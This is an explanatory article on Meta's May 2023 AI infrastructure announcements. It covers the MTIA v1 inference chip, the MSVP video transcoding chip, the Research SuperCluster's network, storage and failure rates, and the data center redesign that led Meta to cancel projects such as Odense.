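# Meta's May 2023 AI infrastructure announcements: the MTIA v1 and MSVP chips, the Research SuperCluster and a new data center design

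## What did Meta announce in May 2023, and why was it rebuilding its infrastructure?

On 18 May 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, held an online event called AI Infra @Scale to describe the chips, computers and buildings it was preparing for artificial intelligence. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, opened and closed it. The programme on the event page, Meta's *AI Infra @Scale 2023* (2023), ran for a little over two hours and had six technical talks, four of them about hardware:

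- MTIA v1, the first Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, is a chip that Meta designed to run the models that choose what its users see.
- MSVP, the Meta Scalable Video Processor, is a chip that converts uploaded videos into the many formats and qualities that viewers' devices need.
- The Research SuperCluster, or RSC, is a supercomputer for Meta's AI researchers, which had just reached its planned size of 16,000 graphics processors.
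- A new data center design would accommodate liquid-cooled AI hardware and join thousands of AI chips in one network.

The other two talks were about software. One covered PyTorch 2.0, a faster version of the open-source framework Meta uses to build its models, and the other covered AI tools for writing code, including an assistant called CodeCompose.

In *Reimagining Our Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Janardhan justified the work as preparation for new AI research, more AI features in Meta's apps and, in the longer term, the metaverse, the company's plan for shared virtual worlds. He said little about how far Meta's existing equipment had fallen behind. Three weeks earlier, Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023) had reported that Meta invested heavily in AI research but was slow to buy AI hardware for its main business.

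### The models that outgrew the servers

Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by running it over large amounts of data. Inference uses the trained model to produce an output, such as a score for how likely someone is to watch a video. Either job can run on a CPU, the general-purpose processor in any server. But both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and a GPU (graphics processing unit) does many such multiplications at once. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is designed for one kind of task, which makes it faster or more power-efficient but less flexible. MTIA v1 and MSVP are both ASICs.

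That drawback is smaller for video than for AI. When Meta, then called Facebook, announced plans for both kinds of custom chip in March 2019, its engineers noted that video formats follow standards that seldom change. AI models change all the time, and Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) gives two years as a common gap between designing a chip and producing it, by which time the models may look quite different.

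Meta's most important models in 2023 were recommendation models, which rank posts, videos and ads. In *Meta Custom Silicon*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) named inference on these models as the company's primary AI workload. A recommendation model takes in both quantities, such as a person's age, and categories, such as the identity of a post. It passes the quantities through dense neural-network layers. Categories have no numerical size, so for each one the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, in a large store called an embedding table. It then combines these vectors with the output of the dense layers to compute a score.

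The embedding tables make up nearly all of the model's size. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported tables with over 100 billion parameters, compared with tens of millions in the dense layers. In the production models listed in *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025), embeddings account for 90% of the size. The hardware therefore needs a lot of fast memory, and raw computing power alone does not help much. It also has to respond quickly, because Facebook allowed about a tenth of a second to score 150 to 180 items.

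Short videos made all this harder. Meta (2025) explained in a retrospective on its infrastructure that Facebook had originally ranked only material that a person's friends had interacted with, and most people have a few hundred friends. From the late 2010s, users wanted entertaining clips from anyone, so the system had to choose for each person from everything uploaded.

### From CPUs to Intel's accelerator to GPUs

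Meta first handled this load on CPUs. Anderson and colleagues found that the number of servers Facebook used for inference had grown five- to sevenfold in two years, and they expected similar growth to continue. The more complex models also risked missing their time limits on a CPU. Facebook turned to small accelerator cards, with processors specialised for neural-network arithmetic. Six cards shared one host CPU, and each drew about 13 watts and had 16 gigabytes of memory. Facebook could spread a model's embedding tables across several cards. With this system, it could serve a recommendation model that needed five times the computation of those it was then running. Patel and Wong identify the accelerator Meta relied on in this period as Intel's NNP-I.

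At the May event, Meta software engineer Joel Coburn said that demand for inference had quickly outgrown the NNP-I cards, so the company turned to GPUs for their greater computing power. But GPUs "were not designed with inference in mind", and even after a lot of software tuning they ran Meta's real models inefficiently, which made them expensive to deploy. The Next Platform, a trade publication on large-scale computing, reported the talk in detail.

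This was Meta's case for building its own chip, though it seems somewhat at odds with the company's purchases. According to Patel and Wong's data, Meta was the largest single buyer in 2023 of the H100, Nvidia's newest GPU. They judged the H100 the cheapest way to meet most of Meta's training and inference needs. The two views are compatible if Coburn's complaint was about older GPUs, but he did not specify which ones Meta had used.

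The three stages overlapped, as Meta was working on an alternative to bought-in accelerators while it was still learning to use them. According to Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023), the company designed its own chip in 2020, a year before Anderson and colleagues published their account of the accelerator cards.

### The chip that Meta did not roll out

The Reuters investigation drew on interviews with 12 people and on a September 2022 memo in which Janardhan told staff that Meta had "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes" for AI. Two people told Reuters that Meta had started to use an in-house inference chip alongside its CPUs. By 2021, they said, this combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs, and the chip could not handle as many types of model. Executives then called off the chip's large-scale rollout, planned for 2022. One source said they ordered billions of dollars'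 worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill declined to comment on whether the company had abandoned the chip.

In April, Reuters reported that Meta would not widely deploy its first in-house AI chip, but did not name the chip. After the May event, Paul and Nellis, also writing for Reuters, mentioned that report alongside the newly revealed MTIA v1. Joshi, in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, explicitly identified the chip as MTIA. Joshi called it "defunct" and wrote that Meta had planned a full-scale rollout for 2022, but found the chip less viable by then and decided against wide use. This may not be independent confirmation, since the account closely follows the Reuters chronology, including a successor due in 2025.

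Other evidence supports this. Before the event, SemiAnalysis' *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice* described Meta's attempts to make AI chips on a 7-nanometre manufacturing process as failures, and MTIA v1 is a 7-nanometre chip. Two years later, Coburn and colleagues at Meta called MTIA 1 "experimental" and used the phrase "deployed at scale" only for its successor.

However, Meta did not mention a cancelled rollout in its post on the chip, and Janardhan wrote of deploying MTIA and GPUs side by side as a plan for the future. Patel and Wong also noticed that the chips in Meta's video carry markings from late August 2021. That leaves little time for Meta to have used them and found them inadequate "by 2021", though earlier samples may have existed. According to a 2024 story from The Verge, as copied by The Verge Today, Meta said after announcing its second chip that both generations were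 in production. Meta's later figure of "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips deployed does not settle whether the first chip's rollout was cancelled, because Meta did not break the figure down by generation.

Most likely, the dropped chip was MTIA v1 and Meta dropped only its large rollout. Smaller-scale use of the chip would fit all these accounts except for Joshi's word "defunct".

### Buildings for a different kind of machine

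GPUs draw more power than CPUs and give off more heat. To train a model together, they must also be close to one another and connected by a fast dedicated network. Meta's data centers weren't suited to any of this. According to Janardhan's memo and four of Reuters' sources, the sites needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times their existing networking capacity, so they had to be "entirely redesigned". Meta also wrote in a retrospective that, while building their first cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, its engineers realised they had to plan floor space, cooling, hardware, network, storage and software together.

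The redesign interrupted some construction already under way. In December 2022 Meta stopped work on two data center buildings at Odense in Denmark and cancelled a 2.4 billion kroner ($342 million) contract it had signed with the builder Per Aarsleff that August. Bloomberg's *Meta Stops Planned $342 Million Data Center Expansion in Denmark* (2022) reported that the foundations, sewers and cables were already in place, along with a canteen and parking for 1,000 cars. Two older data centers at Odense stayed open, and Meta continued building a third that was nearly complete.

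Odense was part of a wider review. DCD, a trade publication on data centers, learned that Meta had 11 projects under development and was reworking some of them for new designs that were not yet finished. Its sources expected every site except Odense to eventually get some kind of data center. A spokesman, asked why Meta could not adapt Odense too, said the site did not fit the company's current AI capacity needs. By February Meta had also paused projects in Texas, Alabama and Idaho, according to DCD's *Meta to cut data center spend*. In its results for the last quarter of 2022, Meta (2023) confirmed the "cancellation of multiple data center projects" and recorded a $1.34 billion charge for the assets it gave up.

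Meta gave AI as its main reason for rebuilding its infrastructure, but it was also trying to cut costs. It had announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, and the same spokesman linked the Odense decision to the goal of "a more streamlined organization". In October 2022, Meta had forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023 and attributed substantially all of the growth to AI. By February 2023 it had lowered the forecast to $30 billion to $33 billion, attributing the reduction to lower construction spending under the new, cheaper design. DCD pointed out that outsiders could not tell how much of the saving came from the design and how much from building less.

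Meta began rebuilding its infrastructure largely to improve recommendations, rather than to run generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that write text or make images. Janardhan's memo dates from September 2022, and Meta told an industry summit in October that its new facilities would use liquid cooling. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November. As late as February 2023, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that "basically all" of the company's AI capacity went to ads, feeds and Reels, its short-video format. ChatGPT later made the shortage of computing power more urgent, as five of Reuters' sources said.

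### How new the announcements were

The data center design was the only one of the four projects Meta presented in May 2023 that had not yet been built. Paul and Nellis reported that the company would break ground on the first such facility later that year.

MTIA v1 was a three-year-old design, and the chips in Meta's video were nearly two years old. MSVP was about the same age. Patel and Wong wrote that it was deployed in 2021, and the event's programme described it as already part of a system that processed billions of videos a day. Meta (2023) called MSVP its first ASIC developed in-house, whereas Patel and Wong wrote that Meta had designed it jointly with the chip company Broadcom. They cited no document for this, but it is plausible, since in 2019 Facebook named Broadcom as one of two partners for a video chip.

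When Meta announced RSC in January 2022, the cluster had 6,080 GPUs, and the company promised in *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) to finish building it by the middle of that year. In May 2023, Meta (2023) announced that it had finished the second phase, which brought the total to 16,000 GPUs. Researchers had been using RSC before the second phase was finished. In a longer version of Janardhan's post, Meta (2023) wrote that the cluster had already supported work on LLaMA, the large language model the company had shared earlier that year.

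Patel and Wong wrote the day after the event that Meta was "only talking about the old chips they already have", just as the replacements were nearly ready. Their example was RSC, which Meta described at length after it had started work on much larger clusters of newer GPUs. The dates support their criticism of the two chips and most of RSC, but not of the data center design, which was a real change of plan for which Meta had already abandoned buildings.

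However, Meta acknowledged that it had designed its AI chip in 2020 and had not yet optimised it for the most complex models. It presented the programme as a first attempt that had taught it "invaluable lessons" about architecture and software. It did not say how many of the chips it had installed, and a spokesperson declined to comment when Paul and Nellis asked about the deployment timetable.

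## How did the two chips, MTIA v1 and MSVP, work, and how well did they perform?

MTIA v1 and MSVP do different jobs, but Meta packaged them in much the same way. Both chips are mounted on small M.2 cards, twelve to a server, with an ordinary CPU that distributes the work. Each chip draws little power, so a server gets its performance from running many in parallel.

### MTIA v1: specifications

An AI chip's peak speed depends on how it stores numbers. INT8 uses eight-bit integers, while FP16 uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are more precise but take twice the space. Trillions of operations per second are called TOPS for integers and TFLOPS for floating-point numbers. The table combines figures from Meta's 2023 post on the chip with those in the 2025 paper by Coburn and colleagues.

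| Feature | MTIA v1 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 7 nm |
| Die size | 19.3 × 19.1 mm, about 369 mm² |
| Clock speed | 800 MHz |
| Peak speed, INT8 | 102.4 TOPS |
| Peak speed, FP16 | 51.2 TFLOPS |
| Local memory in each processing element | 128 KB at 0.4 TB/s |
| Shared on-chip memory (SRAM) | 128 MB at 0.8 TB/s |
| External memory (LPDDR5) | 176 GB/s; 32–64 GB or up to 128 GB |
| Thermal design power | 25 W or 35 W |

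The sources disagree on the last two rows. Thermal design power is the heat that a chip's cooling must be able to remove. Meta gave it as 25 watts in 2023, but Coburn and colleagues gave 35 watts and said the chip typically drew 25. For external memory, Meta's post gave a maximum of 128 GB, and Coburn and colleagues gave 32 to 64 GB. Lapukhov and Björlin's Meta slides, *Leading with open Models, frameworks, and systems*, listed 32 GB. Meta probably designed the chip to support 128 GB but installed less.

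The same slides compare MTIA v1 with the accelerators Meta used before it, which ran on 12 watts and reached 30 to 45 TOPS in INT8 and 4 to 6 TFLOPS in FP16. Per watt, MTIA v1 was slightly to moderately better in INT8 (4.1 TOPS against 2.5 to 3.8) and four to six times better in FP16. The FP16 gain was probably more useful, since Coburn and colleagues wrote two years later that Meta had still not widely adopted INT8 for its models' weights, the numbers learned in training.

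### How a job runs on the chip

A job starts on the server's host CPU, which sends it to the chip over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and an add-in card. On the chip, a control core (a single ARM processor) runs firmware that allocates memory and starts the work. An eight-by-eight grid of 64 identical processing elements, or PEs, does the computing. A mesh network connects the PEs to one another and to the memory. One job can use the whole grid, or several jobs can each use part of it.

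Every PE contains two small processor cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. According to Patel and Wong, Meta licensed them from the company Andes. The cores run the program but leave most of the heavy arithmetic to fixed-function units, circuits that each do one kind of operation. Coburn and colleagues explain these units in their account of the successor chip, which kept much of the design:

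1. The fabric interface copies data from the shared SRAM or external memory into the PE's local memory.
2. The memory layout unit rearranges the data if necessary, for example by transposing a matrix.
3. The dot product engine multiplies matrices. It holds one block of numbers in place and streams the other past it.
4. The reduction engine adds up the partial results and can pass them to a neighbouring PE.
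5. The SIMD engine applies the nonlinear functions that a neural network needs between its layers.

A command processor tracks which steps depend on others, so each unit can start as soon as its inputs are ready. The fabric interface can fetch the next block while the dot product engine multiplies the current one.

### Why memory limits the chip

MTIA v1 can do up to 51.2 trillion FP16 operations a second, but its external LPDDR5 memory supplies only 176 billion bytes a second. The chip must therefore do about 290 operations on each byte it fetches from that memory to keep its arithmetic units busy.

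Embedding lookups fall far short of that. The chip reads a vector from a table and adds it to others, which takes one addition for each two-byte number, or half an operation per byte. At that rate, the external memory can supply data for only 88 billion operations a second, less than 0.2% of the peak.

Dense layers do better because they reuse their weights. If a model scores a batch of 100 items, it uses each two-byte weight in 100 multiplications and 100 additions, or 100 operations per byte. If the weights came from LPDDR5, the chip would need about 290 operations per byte, and so a batch of about 290 items, to stay busy, but Facebook's systems in 2021 ranked 150 to 180 at a time. The shared SRAM lowers the requirement to 64 operations per byte, and the local memory inside each PE lowers it to 2. Fitting the dense layers in SRAM therefore helps a great deal. In FP16, a model with 50 million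 dense parameters would need 100 MB of the 128 MB for them.

The embedding tables have to stay in external memory, often spread across several chips. PCIe switches in the server let the twelve accelerators exchange data without going through the host CPU. The Next Platform pointed out that the accelerators can also access the host's 96 GB of memory, which can hold the overflow from very large tables.

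A single chip offers 4.1 TOPS per watt at 25 watts, but efficiency is lower when the rest of the server's power use is included. Twelve chips offer about 1,230 TOPS in a server that draws 780 watts, or 1.58 TOPS per watt. The Next Platform calculated almost the same figure, 1.57, for a DGX H100, Nvidia's eight-GPU server. Both server figures are based on peak speed, which real models rarely approach. The writer strongly suspected that Meta's server cost much less for the same work, but gave no prices.

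### Software for MTIA v1

Meta's engineers could write models for the chip in PyTorch, as they did for CPUs and GPUs. A compiler optimises the model as a whole, then produces code for the cores in the PEs. The software also supports eager mode, in which each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it, without compiling the whole model first.

Kernels are the small programs that carry out individual operations. Meta tuned the most important ones by hand and built a language, KNYFE, that generates kernels from short descriptions. In 2023 it was also adding support for Triton, a kernel language developed for GPUs. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes that work on the successor chip. Patel and Wong suggested that the first MTIA was best understood as a way to develop this software.

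### The test on five recommendation models

Meta compared MTIA v1 with an NNP-I card and a GPU on five recommendation models, two of low complexity, two of medium complexity and one of high complexity. It measured how many trillion operations per second each device achieved per watt. Meta reported that MTIA v1 was the most efficient on the four simpler models. The results for the two most demanding models were:

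| Performance per watt (TFLOPS/W) | NNP-I | MTIA v1 | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second medium-complexity model | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| High-complexity model | 0.012 | 0.061 | 0.129 |

MTIA v1 was about a fifth more efficient than the GPU on the medium model, but the GPU was more than twice as efficient on the complex one. Meta said its chip handled small matrices and small batches well, while the GPU did better on larger ones because its software was more mature. Meta expected MTIA v1 to catch up as the chip's software improved.

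In 2023 Meta's engineers also presented a paper on the chip at ISCA, a computer architecture conference. Its overall result was less favourable, with MTIA v1 averaging 0.9 times the GPU's performance per watt on recommendation models. This is consistent with a lead on four models out of five if most of the leads were small or the average gave complex models more weight. On matrix multiplication alone, the paper reported up to twice the GPU's performance per watt.

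Meta's Roman Levenstein said at the May event that the models spent most of their time in fully connected layers, which consist of matrix multiplication. Embedding lookups took the next largest share, followed by many small operations such as joining and transposing data. A chip's twofold advantage in matrix multiplication therefore shrinks across a whole model if it handles the other operations less well.

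Meta did not name the GPU. Patel and Wong asked around and concluded that it was probably an older one from Nvidia's Ampere generation. They considered the comparison fairer than it sounds, because MTIA v1 was old too, but they expected MTIA v1 to perform worse than Nvidia's newer chips on most workloads. Joshi called Meta's results "mediocre".

The weakness on complex models was serious because Meta expected its models to need even more computing over the next eighteen months, as Coburn showed at the May event. That weakness is consistent with the reported decision to drop the large 2022 rollout, although outsiders can't tell how much of the gap better software would have closed.

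### Why Meta wanted a video chip

Meta encodes each version of an uploaded video with a codec, a standard for compressing video. According to Meta's *MSVP* (2023), each new generation of codecs compresses video about 50% better but needs ten times the computation. Facebook alone has more than 4 billion video views a day, so better compression saves a great deal of data.

A small share of videos accounts for most of the viewing time, so heavy computation on every upload would be wasteful. Meta first encoded each video with little computation, usually in the older H.264 codec. If enough people watched, it made better-compressed versions in newer codecs such as VP9 or AV1. More efficient encoding would let Meta make these versions for more videos.

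### From one upload to many versions

MSVP first decodes the uploaded video into uncompressed images. It accepts H.264, HEVC, VP9 and AV1, using a decoder Meta bought from a supplier. *Efficient video processing at scale using MSVP* (2023), a paper by the chip's designers, attributes the decision to buy a decoder to a tight schedule and the difficulty of testing a new one.

Next, the chip resizes the images, typically to between four and six resolutions. Uploads come in odd sizes, such as 1,070 pixels high instead of the usual 1,080, so Meta built a scaler that accepts any resolution up to 4K. The encoder then compresses each version in H.264 or VP9. The chip decodes the upload only once for all the versions.

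Finally, MSVP scores the quality of each version against the original at several screen sizes. The designers compared the chip's scores on one common measure with human ratings from four public collections of images and videos. The chip's scores matched the human ratings about as well as scores from standard software did.

The encoder saves space mainly by describing each block of an image in terms of image data the viewer's device already has. If a car moves across the screen, the encoder can refer to the car in an earlier frame and store only the movement and any remaining differences. Software usually searches for the best match step by step, using each result to choose where to look next. MSVP can't search as flexibly, but it can check many positions, earlier frames and block shapes at once.

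The encoder also has to choose among many ways to store each block. It looks for the one with the lowest value of *J = D + λR*, where *D* is the loss of quality, *R* is the number of bits and *λ* sets the weight given to bits relative to quality. *D* is easy to calculate for many options in parallel, but *R* is harder because the last stage of compression works in sequence, so the exact number of bits a block needs depends on what the encoder stored before it. MSVP evaluates several blocks at once, before that information is available, so it estimates *R* from a simplified version of the context. The designers reported that this had minimal impact on quality.

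Software running on a processor in the MSVP chip sets how many bits each frame gets, so Meta can adjust the rules for allocating bits without making a new chip.

### Speed and quality

MSVP can turn one 4K video into five outputs at 15 frames per second at its highest quality setting, or at 60 at standard quality. The module draws about 10 watts. In 2019 Facebook asked the industry to aim for at least two 4K streams at 60 frames per second within the same power, so MSVP reached about half that target.

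Meta reported that MSVP encoded H.264 about 9 times as fast as the software encoder libx264, and VP9 about 50 times as fast as libvpx at its "speed 2" setting. The designers' paper gives a slightly lower H.264 figure, 7.8 times, at a quality similar to libx264's "medium" setting. The designers tested 83 user-style videos, comparing a CPU server with the same server plus twelve MSVP chips. Dividing the speedups by twelve gives each chip about two-thirds of the CPU server's H.264 speed and about four times its VP9 speed.

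To compare quality, Meta used the Bjøntegaard delta rate, or BD-rate. Engineers encode the same videos with each encoder at many settings and plot quality against the number of bits. The BD-rate is the average percentage difference in bits between two encoders at equal quality. A BD-rate of −20% means an encoder needs on average 20% fewer bits than the other.

According to Meta's post, MSVP produced better H.264 quality than libx264's "slow" setting, which compresses more thoroughly than "medium". Its VP9 quality fell between libvpx's "speed 1" and the faster, lower-quality "speed 2". It was closer to speed 1 on videos that had already been compressed, as most uploads have been. MSVP's best quality and highest speed come from different settings.

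### The missing AV1 encoder

The first MSVP can decode AV1 but cannot encode it. Meta wanted hardware for most of its video work as soon as possible, so it left AV1 encoding to the next generation of the chip. Patel and Wong wrote that this second MSVP allowed Meta to use AV1 so widely in Reels.

Hassene Tmar, a technical program manager at Meta, gave a different account in 2025. In Streaming Media's *How Meta Deploys AV1 on Facebook From Reels to Stories to Messenger*, he said that Meta had introduced AV1 in Reels around 2021–2022 using SVT-AV1, an open-source software encoder, and that AV1 had since grown to about 70% of viewing. In Streaming Media's *How Meta Transcodes Video in the Cloud*, he said that Meta still made its AV1 versions of popular videos in software. His account is the better guide to how AV1 spread because it is first-hand and more detailed.

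MSVP still helps with AV1 indirectly. To find the best settings for a popular video, Meta may run 35 trial encodes, covering five quality levels at each of seven resolutions. MSVP can run these trials quickly, and the slower software encoder then makes only the versions worth keeping.

### Who designed MSVP?

Patel and Wong claim that Broadcom co-designed both MSVP, which Meta called an in-house chip, and its successor. Facebook's 2019 partnership with Broadcom and another chip company, VeriSilicon, doesn't prove this, because it may have produced the earlier generation of Meta video chip that the designers' paper mentions.

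"In-house" may also mean different things in the two accounts. Meta's engineers describe the scaler, encoder and quality-scoring circuits as their own designs but say the decoder came from outside. A partner could still have helped turn Meta's designs into a finished chip.

### How Meta uses MSVP

Meta first used MSVP to make the basic versions of every uploaded video. The designers reported that people could share their videos sooner and that Meta could make a 1080p version of every video at upload. In 2025 Tmar said the chip still did this job, mainly in VP9, with H.264 kept mostly for older devices. Live streaming still ran mostly in software, although Meta had also named it as a purpose of the chip.

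In a March 2026 post, Meta described how MSVP fits into FFmpeg, the open-source video tool it uses to process more than a billion uploads a day. Meta connected the chip through the standard interfaces that FFmpeg provides for hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, so its engineers can use the same tools for all of them. It keeps the MSVP code private because only Meta has the chip, so FFmpeg's other developers couldn't test the code.

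## How were the Research SuperCluster and the new data center design built?

The Research SuperCluster uses commercially available Nvidia processors rather than custom chips like MTIA v1 and MSVP. It has 2,000 DGX A100 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, for a total of 16,000 GPUs. Meta worked mainly on connecting the servers, supplying them with data and keeping them running.

Meta put RSC's computing power at almost 5 exaflops, or 5 quintillion calculations a second. This figure is for mixed precision, in which the GPUs do most of their multiplication with 16-bit numbers and use 32-bit numbers for steps that require more accuracy. It works out at about 312 teraflops per GPU, the A100's theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers. The usual ranking of supercomputers relies on Linpack, a test with 64-bit numbers. Peckham (2022), in *Facebook Parent Meta's New AI Supercomputer Will Be 'World's Fastest'*,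 estimated that the full RSC would reach about 227 petaflops on that test, less than a twentieth of Meta's figure.

### The network

When many GPUs train one model, they divide the data among themselves. Each GPU uses its share to compute a gradient, a list of suggested changes to the model's parameters. The GPUs must combine their gradients before they start the next batch, so one slow link can delay thousands of GPUs.

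The gradient of a 65-billion-parameter model takes up 130 GB in 16-bit numbers, and each server sends about twice that with a common method of combining gradients. A DGX A100 in RSC can send 200 GB a second over its eight network connections, so the exchange takes about 1.3 seconds. Meta's LLaMA model of that size took about five seconds per batch, judging by the figures in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Software can overlap some of the exchange with calculation, but a much slower network would leave the GPUs waiting.

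RSC's servers communicate over InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in supercomputers, arranged as a three-level Clos network. In a Clos network, each bottom-level switch connects to several switches above it, so data can take many routes. RSC's switches have as much bandwidth going up as coming down, so in principle all the servers can send at full speed at once.

This arrangement also limits the cluster's size. Nvidia's InfiniBand switches of that generation had 40 ports, so a bottom-level switch could use 20 for GPUs and 20 for links to the level above. Two levels of switches can serve 800 GPUs at full bandwidth, and three levels can serve 40³/4, or 16,000. That is probably why a Meta spokesperson told Peckham that RSC could not grow beyond 16,000 GPUs without extra hops or a loss of bandwidth.

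*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a layout that fits this arithmetic. Each rack holds two servers, and ten racks form a pod. The first GPU in each of a pod's 20 servers connects to one switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. GPUs in matching positions within a pod can therefore reach one another through a single switch, while traffic between pods goes through higher levels of the network.

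InfiniBand was expensive, and Meta later found that it could often do without it. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained the Llama 2 models partly on RSC and partly on a production cluster that used RoCE, a cheaper Ethernet-based technology. Both clusters had A100 GPUs and 200-gigabit-per-second connections. RoCE scaled almost as well as InfiniBand up to 2,000 GPUs, though this does not show how it would have performed across all 16,000 of RSC's GPUs.

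### Storage and private data

Meta built a storage service for RSC called AIRStore, which prepares a dataset once and keeps the result for later training runs. In 2023 it had 80 petabytes of cache and over 500 petabytes of bulk storage, and it could deliver up to 16 terabytes a second.

Training language models required little of this capacity. The LLaMA training text took up less than 5 terabytes, which AIRStore could deliver in about 0.3 seconds at full speed. Meta also wanted to train on images and video, which take up far more space.

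Meta also wanted to use data from its own apps, for example to recognise harmful posts. Its previous research cluster had used only public datasets. In RSC, Meta kept user data encrypted until just before training and cut the cluster off from the wider internet. Staff had to put each dataset through a privacy review before importing it.

### The plan and the outcome

Meta delivered the number of GPUs it had promised in January 2022, but it took longer than planned and had less storage to show for it:

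| | Plan, January 2022 | Announcement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Mixed-precision computing | Nearly 5 exaflops | Almost 5 exaflops |
| Completion | Mid-2022 | Complete by 18 May 2023 |
| Bulk storage | About 1 exabyte | Over half an exabyte |
| Data delivery | 16 TB/s | Up to 16 TB/s |
| Meta's ranking of RSC | Fastest AI supercomputer in the world | One of the fastest |

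Meta was not entirely consistent about the date in its 2022 post, since it also wrote of adding GPUs "through 2022". Even so, it announced completion more than four months after the end of that year and did not explain the delay. Shortages of chips and network parts had already made the first phase difficult. The more modest ranking is unsurprising, as Peckham had pointed out in 2022 that several rivals were coming, including Leonardo, a European machine with about 14,000 A100s.

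Meta describes all 16,000 GPUs in the Research SuperCluster as Nvidia A100s, as do Kokolis and colleagues. DCD reported after the May event that Meta had added nearly 10,000 V100s, an older Nvidia model. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the same article gives the total as 2,000 DGX A100 systems. Meta's previous research cluster used V100s, which may have caused the confusion.

### Training LLaMA and other models

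Meta's main example of what RSC could do was LLaMA 65B, the largest of its first LLaMA models. Meta trained it on 2,048 GPUs, about an eighth of the finished cluster. Each GPU processed about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so together they processed about 778,000. At that rate, processing 1.4 trillion tokens takes almost 21 days.

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that the run used 49% of the GPUs' theoretical peak. The 21 days also cover only the final run of one model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues estimated that they had used 2,048 GPUs for about five months to develop all four LLaMA models. The four final runs took 1.77 million GPU-hours, or 36 days on 2,048 GPUs, which is only about a quarter of the total.

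Meta also claimed large savings on other projects:

- NLLB-200, which translates between 200 languages, took seven to ten days to train instead of a month.
- Pretraining a speech translator for Hokkien, a mainly spoken language, took just under a month instead of two.
- A theorem-proving project used 2,000 GPUs and finished "significantly ahead of schedule".

These are Meta's own comparisons, and the company did not say how many GPUs each project would have used elsewhere. The savings could have come from newer chips, the network or using more GPUs. In its early benchmarks from 2022, Meta reported that RSC trained large language models three times as fast as its older systems and ran some computer vision work up to 20 times as fast.

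### Why Meta built a separate cluster

At the May event, Meta software engineer Kalyan Saladi gave three reasons for not putting RSC's GPUs in ordinary Meta data centers, DCD reported. Air cooling was not good enough for large-scale training, so Meta turned to liquid. Packing so many GPUs into one building took far more power per rack than usual. The network required all the GPUs to be within a limited distance of one another.

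Kokolis and colleagues, however, wrote that RSC had not needed extensive custom data center design, which helped Meta get it running in 18 months. Both descriptions could be true if RSC was unusual for Meta but fairly standard for a supercomputer.

Saladi also said that hardware failed more often than expected in the first phase, so the team built better tools to detect and fix faults, and that the network needed a lot of tuning. Kokolis and colleagues later reported that faulty links had reduced bandwidth by up to 50–75% while Meta was bringing RSC into service. Meta now uses adaptive routing, in which switches send data around bad or congested links.

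According to Meta, RSC's availability was consistently above 95% by the end of the second phase, even though the company had added about 10,000 GPUs while research continued. Meta did not define availability, so readers can infer little from this figure about how often individual training runs failed.

### How often the hardware failed

Kokolis and colleagues at Meta studied 11 months of records from RSC and a sister cluster half its size. The records, mostly from late 2023 and 2024, covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. They compared how each job ended with the results of automatic health checks, which ran on every server at least every five minutes. They attributed a job's failure to hardware if a serious check had flagged a fault at about the same time.

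On RSC, hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time. This is because a single fault stops every GPU in a job, so a job on many servers is more likely to fail and loses more work when it does. If a job uses *N* servers and each fails at a rate *r*, the average time between failures is 1/(*N* × *r*).

RSC had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. From this rate, Kokolis and colleagues projected that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours. They also reported an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but the same formula gives about 29 hours. The 7.9-hour figure is probably wrong, because elsewhere the researchers gave about 10 hours for jobs four times as large.

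To limit the damage, researchers save checkpoints, copies of the model from which training can resume. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If each save takes a time *w*, the best interval is approximately:

√(2*w* / (*N* × *r*))

At RSC's later failure rate, a run the size of LLaMA 65B, on 256 servers, would fail about every 14 hours, or some 35 times in three weeks. If each save took five minutes, the best interval between saves would be about an hour and a half. The researchers estimated that runs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs spent around 90% of their time on useful work, assuming saves and restarts took five minutes each. To reach 90% on 12,000 GPUs, Meta would have to cut failures to about one per thousand server-days or shorten each save to about ten seconds.

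Some servers failed repeatedly without triggering the usual repairs. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 of these "lemon nodes" across the two clusters, 24 of them in RSC, and reported that removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%. They also claimed that this could improve the completion rate of large jobs by over 30%. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, could not see how they reached that figure, according to the commentary *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. The doubt is reasonable, since raising the completion rate from 86% to 96% is an improvement of only about 12%.

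Lockwood also questioned the explanation for RSC's failure rate, which was nearly three times that of the smaller cluster. The Meta researchers suggested that RSC's jobs put more strain on the GPUs, but Lockwood asked whether RSC's hardware was older. Lockwood found little in the study that would surprise supercomputing specialists, but praised Meta for publishing it.

### A building for future chips

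RSC's needs for cooling, power and closely spaced GPUs had been exceptional within Meta. Meta planned to meet these needs in its regular buildings with the new data center design. Alan Duong, who led Meta's data center engineering, presented the design at the May event.

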